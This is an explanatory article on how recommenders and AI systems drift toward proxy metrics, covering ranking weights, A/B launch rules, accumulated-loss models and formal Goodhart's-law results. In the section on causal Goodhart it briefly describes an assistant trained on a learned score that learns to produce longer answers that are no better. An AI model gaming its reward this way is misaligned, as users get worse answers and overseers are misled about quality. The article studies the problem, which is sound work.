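# How AI recommendation systems drift toward what their metrics reward and away from their goal

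## What does it mean for a recommender to drift away from its goal?

A recommender is a system that picks or ranks options for a person. Examples include social media feeds, video home pages, search engines, online shops, music services, and AI assistants that advise users what to buy or do. Each recommender has an underlying goal, such as helping people find videos they are glad to have watched. Engineers can't directly measure whether millions of people are glad, so they use a proxy metric, a related quantity they can measure, such as minutes watched. They revise the recommender repeatedly and keep the revisions that raise the metric. A recommender drifts when many revisions chosen this way gradually make its recommendations serve the underlying goal less well, even though each revision may have looked like an improvement when engineers approved it.

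### How a recommender orders its options

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description of the design that most large recommenders share. The system starts with every item the service could show, except those that moderators have removed. A fast, rough filter cuts this pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model then scores the candidates and ranks them from highest to lowest. Many systems finally compare the items with one another so that one channel or topic does not fill the screen.

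The scoring step matters most for drift. The model predicts how this particular person would respond to this particular item, usually in several ways at once, and a formula combines the predictions into one number. Meta (2023) published a shortened version of the formula behind Explore, the page on which Instagram users discover new posts. In simpler notation it reads:

Score = a × C + b × L − c × S + …

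Here C, L and S are the predicted probabilities that the user will click on the post, like it, or ask to see less of its kind. The weights a, b and c set how much each response counts. Suppose the weights are 1 for a click, 4 for a like and 10 for a request to see less. Video A has a 30% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a request to see less, so it scores 0.30 + 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.28. Video B, with chances of 15%, 5% and 0.2%, scores 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.33 and ranks higher. If the weight on clicks is doubled, A rises to 0.58 and B only to 0.48, so A ranks higher even though the videos and the user are the same.

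Real formulas have more terms. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2026, counts about sixty predictions, each with its own weight, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and minus 234 for a report. Each weight multiplies a probability, so it does not follow that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect the order at all. People choose these weights and can change them. When Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to a reading quoted in NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. A reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes, compared with ten in the 2026 code, at least before any special boosts.

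Clicks, likes, replies and watch time are forms of engagement, meaning actions that a user takes on an item. Platforms also use quality signals, which are scores that do not depend on who is looking, such as a rating of how much a headline resembles clickbait. None of these measures is the goal itself. Meta describes its score as an "approximation of the value that each media brings to a user", which is fair as long as the approximation is not mistaken for the value.

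### How a revision gets made

A revision might begin with an engineer who thinks that the weight on replies is too high or that a new model would predict clicks more accurately. The team usually tries the idea on stored data first and then runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the revised system and others the current one. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes how the company runs live tests on its search engine, typically starting with 0.1% of people. Analysts compare the two groups on a long list of metrics, including what people clicked, how many searches they made, how often they gave up on a search and how long they took to click on a result.

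The launch rule is the result a revision must show to be kept. Google states its rule in terms of the goal, saying that a change doesn't launch unless it can be shown to make things better for people. Its account of live tests describes a narrower check, which is whether engagement with the new feature is positive. Google also pays outside raters to judge the quality of results, which gives it evidence that clicks alone would not. At other companies, the rule is often based on a single number, which *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) calls an overall evaluation criterion. Many teams add guardrails, which limit how far other metrics may fall. Teams rarely apply the rule mechanically, though. Participants in the industry workshop behind that paper agreed that managers also weigh drawbacks and benefits that the test metrics leave out.

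If the revision passes, the company releases it to everyone and it becomes the baseline for the next test. The model then keeps changing even if engineers propose nothing further, because it retrains on new data about what users do. Meta retrains the Explore models every hour. Each retraining is also a revision, and its data come from people responding to what the recommender showed them.

The cycle is very fast. Google counted 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches in search in 2023, or about thirteen launches a day. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with over ten million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A person doesn't need to judge each change, either. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta tunes some of them with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search procedure. Engineers give the procedure a goal metric and the largest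 losses they will accept on other metrics, and it finds the settings. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how the company's engineers had to build a central registry for the models behind Instagram, because the models had grown so numerous that it was hard to hold them all to a minimum standard.

X recently reordered millions of feeds by changing one weight in its recommender, a compact example of the whole cycle. Nikita Bier, formerly the company's head of product, said in August 2026 that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry, because angry replies counted as engagement. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company raised the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold and that ragebait fell by an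 order of magnitude. The published code, as JOPR reads it, appears to contain a milder version of the same change, adding 15 to the base weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which quadruples the weight.

### Why an AI assistant counts

An assistant makes a recommendation when someone asks which laptop to buy or whether to accept a job offer, because it selects one answer from many possible ones. The person usually has less to compare that answer with than a user scrolling through a feed. Developers can introduce the proxy when they train the model on people's ratings of its answers and when they decide which version to release, so the assistant doesn't have to compute a weighted sum for each reply.

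Chatbots go through a similar revision cycle. Sigerson and colleagues consider how to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict a ranking change's effect on daily users six months later. They add that a similar problem "may exist for chatbots", where developers adjust the language model or its system prompt, the standing instructions they give it. They are right to be cautious, because the experiments they collect come from feeds, search engines, streaming services, shops and similar products, so the case for assistants currently rests on the similarity of the process.

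### Four things "maximise" can mean

People often say that a platform maximises clicks or watch time, which can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four levels at which a company can pursue a metric.

| Level | What it is | Typical metrics |
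|---|---|---|
| Company-wide objective | Totals that a team or the whole company adopts as its goals | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout objective | The difference, over 6 to 12 months, between users who got a team's new features and a holdout, a group kept without them | Change in views, daily users or quality |
| Launch objective | The difference between two groups in the test of one revision, over 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
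| Ranking function | The score that orders the items for one user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

Suppose a video service's company-wide objective is the number of people who watch each day, and its ranking function orders videos by the predicted chance of a click. Because the function scores each video separately, it can fill the screen with ten near-identical thumbnails that all score highly. A viewer who wanted one such video will still click only once, so total clicks in the A/B test do not change. The final pass for variety exists partly to close this gap between the ranking function and the launch objective.

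The launch objective and the holdout objective differ in time horizon. YouTube once lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. If the launch rule had been "watch time must not fall within two weeks", YouTube would have rejected the change.

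A good holdout result can still be misleading about the company-wide total. Suppose the revised ranking favours loud thumbnails, and video makers respond by producing more of them. Viewers in the holdout choose from the same videos as everyone else, so the change in supply affects both groups and mostly cancels out when they are compared. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar limit in platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers or on users' friends.

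The table leaves out one more gap, between the company-wide objective and what viewers want for themselves. When success is measured by daily users, a viewer who returns gladly counts the same as one who returns out of a habit she would like to break.

This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The better-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is an adage rather than a theorem, and it doesn't specify how quickly the measure fails or under what conditions. Formal models of incomplete metrics try to establish both.

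### Whose goal?

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021) defines a recommender's alignment by the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. A claim of drift is incomplete unless it specifies whose goals the recommender has drifted from, because the same change to the system can help one of these groups and hurt another.

The user's goal is best understood as what she would endorse on reflection, rather than what she chooses in the moment. Many people report watching more television than they approve of afterwards. Feeds show a similar gap. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had participants choose which values their feeds should express and re-ranked their posts to match. The resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their existing engagement-based feeds. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and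 Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished content that draws engagement from content an ideal feed would put first.

The study that 404 Media covered, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also looked for a cause. Its researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and surveyed them about their values. Posts from accounts that people followed reflected those values, while the posts that the algorithm tended to amplify conflicted with them. The mismatch was clearest in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. Because the study was observational, it cannot prove that the weight on replies produced the mismatch, although Bier's account supports that explanation. A questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of what people want, since respondents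 like to give answers that others would approve of. Ziv Epstein, a co-author, worried that feeds built on stated values could become echo chambers.

The company's goal is long-run success, meaning users who stay and revenue that lasts. This often conflicts with the user's considered interest. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues give the example of a service that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time in the app, which may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction. The company's goal can also conflict with its own metrics. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described games that charge players so aggressively that revenue rises at first and then falls as people leave. Such a change passes its test because of the early rise, but it ends up harming both the company and its customers.

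A recommender's wider social effects can reach people who may never have opened the app. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. An earlier experiment on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, so the result may not hold for every feed. Whether the shift was harmful depends on one's politics, but a company that based launch decisions on engagement would have approved the algorithmic feed without detecting the change in opinions.

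### What drift is not

Recommendations can get worse for reasons unrelated to the choice of metric, the simplest being a bug. A faulty update lowers quality on a particular day, and undoing the update restores it. Drift can't be reversed by undoing a single update, because the loss is spread over many revisions that each worked as intended.

A model can also become outdated because the world has changed, as when a news recommender trained on data from a quiet year is used during an election. Engineers often call this "model drift", which is easy to confuse with the drift discussed here. Retraining on fresh data fixes an outdated model but not a recommender that has drifted from its goal, because the retrained model is still optimized for the same proxy metric.

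Manipulation by outsiders is the hardest of these to distinguish from drift. Some users coordinate false reports to push a rival's posts down, and the obvious response is to discount those reports. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding by Facebook that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for groups such as Christians and African Americans. They mainly reposted copied content that had already drawn high engagement. Facebook could remove the pages, but its ranking function would still reward the kind of content they posted.

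## How do losses too small to notice add up?

Suppose each revision to a recommender lowers the value of its recommendations by 0.1%. After 500 revisions, they retain about 61% of their original value (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). The loss per revision is invented, but 500 revisions is a modest number. Google launched about that many changes to its search engine every five to six weeks in 2023, although many of them will have affected only a small part of search.

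Now suppose that each revision is equally likely to raise or lower the value by 0.1%. Each error is as large as before, but most of them cancel, so the total is far smaller. After 500 revisions the value will typically have risen or fallen by 0.1% times the square root of 500, or about 2%. A loss of 0.01% per revision, a tenth of the size, would lower the value by about 5% over the same period because every error is in the same direction.

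### Why each loss escapes notice

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022), a paper on common mistakes in online experiments, gives a rule of thumb for how many users a test needs. Each group needs 16 × σ² / δ² users, where σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest change the test should detect. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ.

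Suppose a company asks users whether their last visit was worth the time, and half say yes, so the variance is 0.25. A loss of 0.1% lowers the share from 50% to 49.95%, so δ is 0.0005 and each group needs 16 million answers. The accumulated loss of 39% would lower the share to about 30%, which the company could detect with roughly a hundred answers per group, but only if it had kept the original system for comparison. An ordinary A/B test compares a revision with the current system, which already includes the earlier losses.

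Medical researchers call a similar problem bio-creep. Some drug trials test only whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can pass and then become the standard that the next drug is tested against. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the permitted loss partly on older trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo. Drug trials at least measure the health outcome the drug is meant to improve. A recommender's launch rule usually relies on a proxy, which can give the losses a consistent direction even when the engineers' ideas have none.

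### How a launch rule creates a lean

In a simple model, each revision in a large pool of candidates has an effect P on the proxy metric and an effect G on the underlying goal. Both effects average zero across the pool. They are also jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the average G at a given P rises or falls in a straight line with P. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), runs from −1 to 1. If ρ is negative, revisions that raise the proxy tend to lower the goal, as can happen when the proxy omits something that users care about.

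The company launches every revision whose proxy effect exceeds a threshold. To find the average effect of these launches on the goal, start with a revision whose proxy effect is p. Its expected goal effect is

E[G | P = p] = ρ × (σG / σP) × p

where σG and σP are the standard deviations of the two effects, a measure of how widely they vary across the pool. Among launched revisions, the average proxy effect is σP × h(t), where t is the threshold measured in standard deviations. The function h is the normal hazard, φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), which is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the share of candidates above t. Substituting this average for p cancels σP and leaves

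E[G | launched] = ρ × σG × h(t)

In *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, Cunningham (2023) derives an equivalent expression for items that clear a ranking score. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives a version for A/B tests at Netflix, where the "north star" is the metric that most directly measures success. His formula gives the expected gain per candidate, so dividing it by the share of candidates launched gives the gain per launch.

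Suppose ρ is −0.2, σG is 0.5%, and the company launches the half of its candidates that score highest on the proxy. The threshold is then zero and h is about 0.80, so the average launch changes the goal by −0.2 × 0.5% × 0.80 = −0.08%. After 500 launches, the goal has lost about a third of its value.

A correlation of −0.2 is weak enough to be hard to spot. In this example, about 44% of the launched revisions improve the goal, so an engineer who reviewed them one by one would find nearly as many good decisions as bad ones. The expected total loss is smaller than the typical random variation until about 40 launches. By 500 launches, it is more than three times as large as that variation, and the actual total loss would fall between 25% and 40% in about two-thirds of cases.

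Real launch rules tend to be stricter than launching one candidate in two. Kohavi and his co-authors collected published rates at which experiments improve a company's main test metric. The rates were 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search. They treat these figures as rough. The table below keeps the invented values of ρ and σG and changes only the share of candidates launched.

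| Share launched | Average goal effect per launch | Goal after 500 launches | Goal after 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.08% | −33% | −33% |
| 33% | −0.11% | −42% | −30% |
| 10% | −0.18% | −58% | −16% |

A stricter threshold makes the average launch worse, because it selects more extreme values of a misleading proxy. But it also reduces the number of launches, so the same pool of ideas does less damage overall.

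Sigerson and colleagues cite public figures of more than 25,000 experiments a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta. The low end of their range for large platforms is 10,000 a year, which would produce 1,000 launches if 10% succeeded. Many of those launches would concern prices, payments or page layouts. If half of them changed the recommendations, the company would reach 500 such changes in a year. If one in twenty did, it would take ten years.

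### When the same process helps

Changing ρ from −0.2 to +0.2 in the worked case turns the loss of a third into a gain of about 49%. The model therefore doesn't imply that choosing by a proxy is harmful, and evidence from Netflix suggests it can help. Chou examined 15 tests with 50 treatment arms in a programme whose main metric was plays and whose proxy was clicks. The treatments' effects on clicks and plays had a strong positive relationship. Choosing what to launch by clicks alone had a higher expected return in plays than choosing by plays alone, because the tests measured plays much less precisely. But plays are still a company metric, so this result can't show whether viewers were glad they watched.

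More precise tests don't solve the problem when the proxy is misleading. In a noisy test, some revisions pass by luck, and their effects on the goal are closer to those of revisions picked at random. A larger test removes these lucky passes and selects more accurately on the proxy, so the approved revisions tend to move the goal further in the direction given by the sign of ρ. Chou simulated revisions that had no effect on the north star. A rule based only on the proxy approved more of them as the tests grew, unless the proxy and the north star were perfectly correlated.

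The sign of ρ is therefore crucial, and companies can easily misjudge it. An analyst might compare the effects of past experiments on clicks and on retention (whether users keep coming back). But keen users both click more and return more, so if a test group happens to contain more of them, both metrics will appear to improve. Sigerson and colleagues point out that reshuffling users at random, with no real treatment, still produces strong relationships between the metrics. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) found that this shared noise exaggerated the correlation between a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons at Netflix, especially in smaller samples. Such noise could make a slightly negative correlation look positive.

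The goal is often the hardest thing to measure. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) found that in an archive of 262 usable experiments, the north star, a measure of short-term profit, was the least reliably measured metric. Teams that want quick answers have a reason to choose a more sensitive proxy. But *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term north star.

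### Why the correlation may fall over time

A proxy that was a good guide for years can become a bad one as the easy improvements run out. Among 1,000 ideas whose effects on the proxy and the goal have a correlation of +0.3, under the normal model, about 300 raise both, 300 lower both, 200 raise the proxy but lower the goal, and 200 do the reverse. If the team first launches the 300 that raise both, every remaining idea that raises the proxy lowers the goal, even though nobody has changed the metric or the launch rule.

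This depends on the order of launches. A team that looked only at the proxy would have no reason to start with those 300 ideas. But engineers have some sense of what is good for users, so they are likely to fix broken search boxes and slow pages early, because everyone agrees on those fixes, and leave the more controversial ideas for later.

Cunningham plots each experiment as a point, with its effect on one metric on the horizontal axis and its effect on the other on the vertical axis. If the effects are jointly normal with mean zero and don't depend on what else the company launches, the best achievable combinations form an ellipse. A team can improve both metrics until it reaches that boundary, but along the boundary it has to give up some of one to gain more of the other. The correlation between the two effects, ρ, determines how much it gives up. If ρ is +0.5, a team that maximizes the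 proxy gets half the improvement in the goal that it would get by selecting on the goal directly.

Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained programs on imperfect proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. The set of possible behaviours can be represented as a solid shape with flat faces. Moving through its interior towards a higher proxy reward usually raises the true reward too, if the two are reasonably aligned. Once the program reaches a face, it can raise the proxy reward further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure can't be used as a rate for recommenders, because the experiments used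 random proxies, whereas engineers choose theirs deliberately.

Plant breeders have studied a similar problem, because they often select on an index that adds up several traits. A plant that is weak in one trait can only score highly by being strong in another, so the selected plants increasingly combine strengths with weaknesses. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* found that the correlation between traits became more unfavourable after only a few cycles. This decline need not continue. In the simulations of *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses*, the correlation became more negative when selection began and then moved towards zero. Recommenders can also recover, because a new kind of model may create improvements that help both the proxy and the goal.

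People can also lower the correlation by learning how to move the metric. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60. A team that responds by sending users a notification every seven days raises day 7 engagement, but not necessarily day 60 engagement.

A long-run average can mask a falling correlation. Suppose ρ in the worked case falls steadily from +0.2 to −0.2 over 500 launches. The goal rises by about 10% over the first 250 launches, then loses the whole gain over the next 250. Comparing the goal before and after all 500 launches would show no harm, even though by the end the average launch reduces the goal by 0.08%.

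### How far to trust the model

The weakest assumption is probably that ideas have no average effect on the goal. Engineers usually propose a revision because they think it will help someone, and if the average candidate in the worked case improved the goal by 0.08%, the lean would disappear. But the low success rates that Kohavi and his co-authors collected show that most ideas fail to clearly improve even the metric the company tests, so good intentions may not raise that average much. Managers who reject harmful revisions despite a good test result would also weaken the lean, because they add a second filter that is more closely tied to the goal.

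The model also assumes that each revision's effect lasts and doesn't depend on the others. In practice, a new ranking model may replace fifty earlier revisions and remove whatever harm they did. Revisions can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, three teams might each add one daily notification that users barely mind, but the three together might lead people to switch notifications off. Sigerson and colleagues list how to identify such interactions as an open question. Adding up past test results won't answer it, because launched revisions are partly selected for lucky measurements. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains how this selection inflates the estimated effects of launched revisions.

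Chou acknowledges that his formulas treat experiments as independent draws from one fixed pool. In practice, experiments are often related, since a team that gains from one change to notifications will probably try several more. If those changes harm the goal, losses will accumulate faster than the average suggests. He also repeated his simulations with extreme effects more common than in a normal distribution, and his main conclusions held. In that case, though, a few large revisions could account for most of the loss, and a company would have a better chance of finding those than 500 small ones.

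## Why does choosing by an incomplete metric end up hurting the goal?

A metric that leaves out something people care about can still be a good guide for years. It becomes harmful when a company can raise the metric further only by taking attention, money or screen space away from what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this process mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete metric for long enough makes people worse off than when they started.

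### A world with limited resources

In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a numerical value. People value all of them, so raising any one raises true utility, which measures how good the state is overall. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. For example, a screen fits only so many posts and a user has only so many minutes, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.

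A designer can't write down every attribute that people value, so she gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on only some of them and leaves the others "unmentioned". The machine changes the world a little at a time, within a given constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The designer asks it neither to reduce nor to protect the unmentioned attributes. A company that launches successive revisions based on a proxy metric does something similar, although it searches less thoroughly.

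Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose diversity of content is missing from the proxy and is still above its minimum at the end. The machine could then reduce diversity slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score, so the process would not have settled.

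This doesn't yet prove that anyone is worse off. The floors may be tolerable, and the attributes in the proxy have risen.

### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender whose designers care about four attributes: ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The constraint, which represents limited attention and screen space, is

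A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. So the designers use ad revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

Suppose the service starts with a chronological feed that earns little, so A and B are 1, but is diverse and good for the community, so C and D are 7. No attribute can fall below zero. The machine raises A and B equally and takes the resources equally from C and D.

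| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility (all four) | Total without ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20 as the proxy rises from 2 to 10, so someone who approved those early revisions would have been right. Because the constraint depends on squares, a small increase in A at the start reduces C by only a seventh as much. When all four attributes are at 5, C falls by as much as A rises. When A is 7 and C is 1, each small increase in A reduces C by seven times as much. The last step in the table raises the proxy by about 1% and lowers true utility by about 12%.

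Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as how much utility it adds for a given use of resources. They prove that small increases in the proxy also increase true utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the machine doesn't waste resources. A wasteful machine could do harm from the first step by cutting diversity heavily for a tiny gain in ad revenue. In the example, A and B have the highest sensitivity at the start because the chronological feed had neglected them. That advantage is gone once the four attributes are equal, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider updating the proxy at intervals.

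This is a concrete reason why the correlation between a revision's effects on the proxy and on the goal would change sign. Efficient revisions that raise the proxy help the goal up to the balanced state and hurt it after that.

The point at which the revisions start to do harm also depends on whose goal is measured. True utility in this example reflects the designers' goal, which counts ad revenue as a benefit. For a user who cares only about the other three attributes, the total peaks at about 15.8, when the proxy is 6.3. As the proxy rises from 6.3 to 10, the revisions lower her total while still raising the designers' utility. By the end, her total is less than half what it was at the start.

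A real company might never reach the last row of the table, because gains in the proxy eventually become too small for A/B tests to detect. But true utility falls from 20 to 16 while the proxy rises by 40%, so most of the damage happens while the proxy is still improving substantially.

### How bad it can get

True utility in the example never falls below 14.1 because the machine can't push C and D below zero. Theorem 2 concerns cases where these minimums are lower. Suppose true utility is the sum of watch time and well-being, and well-being starts at 10 and falls by the square of watch time. At a watch time of 5, well-being is −15 and true utility is −10. At a watch time of 10, well-being is −90 and true utility is −80. But if each unit of watch time always lowered well-being by half a unit, true utility would keep rising however far well-being fell.

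The theorem separates these two cases by a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact, which means that it has a limited extent and includes its own boundary. So if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or make things worse than the chosen level. The case with the squared cost meets this condition. The case with the constant cost doesn't, because giving up well-being for more watch time always raises utility.

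If the condition holds at every level of utility, optimising any incomplete proxy will push true utility below any given level, as long as the minimum value of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that the machine can pursue while it keeps returning to a tolerable level of utility.

The proof that compactness leads to harm starts with any level of utility, say −100. In the set of feasible states with at least that much utility, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can lower an attribute the proxy omits, if that attribute is above its minimum, and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its true utility must be below −100. Every feasible state with a still higher score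 also has utility below −100, and a machine that maximises the proxy will end up in one of these states.

### When the theorem does not apply

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. Compactness holds whatever the starting point. Maximising the proxy brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero, which is worse than starting with both attributes at 3 but better than starting with both at 2. Similarly, the recommender above would end at a true utility of 14.1 from any starting point, so a service that began at 10 would end up better off.

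Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. There is often a limit to how bad a recommender can be for someone, if only because she can stop using it. Neth shows that the utilities in the example can be transformed to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness then fails, but maximising x still leads away from the best state.

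Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has at least one attribute the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their minimums, so it cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start.

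The recommendation example meets Minimal Balance, because its best state gives 5 to each attribute. It doesn't meet Actual Balance, because a feed with no diversity could still reach a true utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, by dividing the resources equally among the other three attributes. The machine still ends at 14.1, which shows that harm can occur without Actual Balance, even though Actual Balance is enough to guarantee it.

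Neth also suggests two ways to measure the loss. It is about 5.9 compared with the best possible state and about 1.9 compared with the starting state. If the designers could measure and maximise true utility by giving up less than 5.9, they would do better to do that than to maximise the proxy.

All these results describe the long run, without specifying how many revisions it takes to get there. The model also leaves out events that the machine doesn't control, such as a new competitor or a change in what creators produce. But Theorem 1 is more general than the original model in one respect, because its proof, as Neth points out, doesn't require people to value the attributes in the proxy. Maximising watch time would drive diversity and well-being to their floors if they competed with it for resources, even if watch time were worthless in itself.

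### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Competition for resources is only one way a metric can diverge from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the problem.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because a score usually combines what it is meant to measure with some error, so choosing the highest score also favors lucky errors. Suppose a video's score is its quality plus a random error, both following equally wide bell curves. If a video scores 4 points above average, its expected quality is only 2 points above average. It's still a better choice than a random video, but not as good as its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error.

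In the **extremal** form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can break down at the extremes. People who watch 40 minutes of cooking videos a day may well be happier with the service than people who watch 10. If the recommender pushes watch time to five hours, the extra time may replace sleep. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The designers may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary users, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. The recommendation example fits this form, since true utility rises with the proxy up to 10 and then falls.

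The **causal** problem is that a metric can be correlated with the goal even though raising the metric has no effect on the goal. People who enjoy a podcast are more likely to comment on it. If an app makes listeners comment before they can play the next episode, comments will rise but enjoyment won't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models heavily optimised for a learned score, gives an example for AI assistants. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. If the scoring model learns to reward length, the assistant will produce longer answers that are no better.

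In **adversarial** cases, other people can exploit the metric for their own purposes. When an online shop ranks products by average rating, a seller can offer refunds for five-star reviews. Sometimes the company's own incentive creates the problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a video platform pays creators per view, they might cut one tutorial into ten parts.

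These forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. More data would make the video scores more accurate but wouldn't help with the podcast app, where the designers have measured the comments perfectly and misunderstood what causes them.

### When a few extreme errors decide the outcome

Random errors usually make selection less effective but still useful. A few very large errors, however, can make it pointless. Suppose the quality of videos follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The recommender's score for a video equals its quality, except that one video in 10,000 has a misleading thumbnail that adds 10 points. These thumbnails are unrelated to quality. The table shows what happens as the minimum score for a recommendation rises.

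| Minimum score | Selected videos with a misleading thumbnail | Average quality of selected videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Only about one video in 3.5 million has a true quality above 5. At that level, videos with misleading thumbnails far outnumber excellent ones, so strict selection is almost useless here, although moderate selection works very well.

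In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result for a proxy that is the sum of the true value and an error. The outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this happens more slowly than exponential decay at any rate. A bell curve is light-tailed because its extremes become rare very quickly.

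If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of the whole pool as the minimum score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" here means that extreme selection does only as well as choosing at random. That can still be worse than moderate selection, as in the table when the minimum score rises from 3 to 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm. They study the correlation between the metric and the goal among the highest-scoring options. If the metric's errors follow a bell curve, this correlation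 shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it can become negative.

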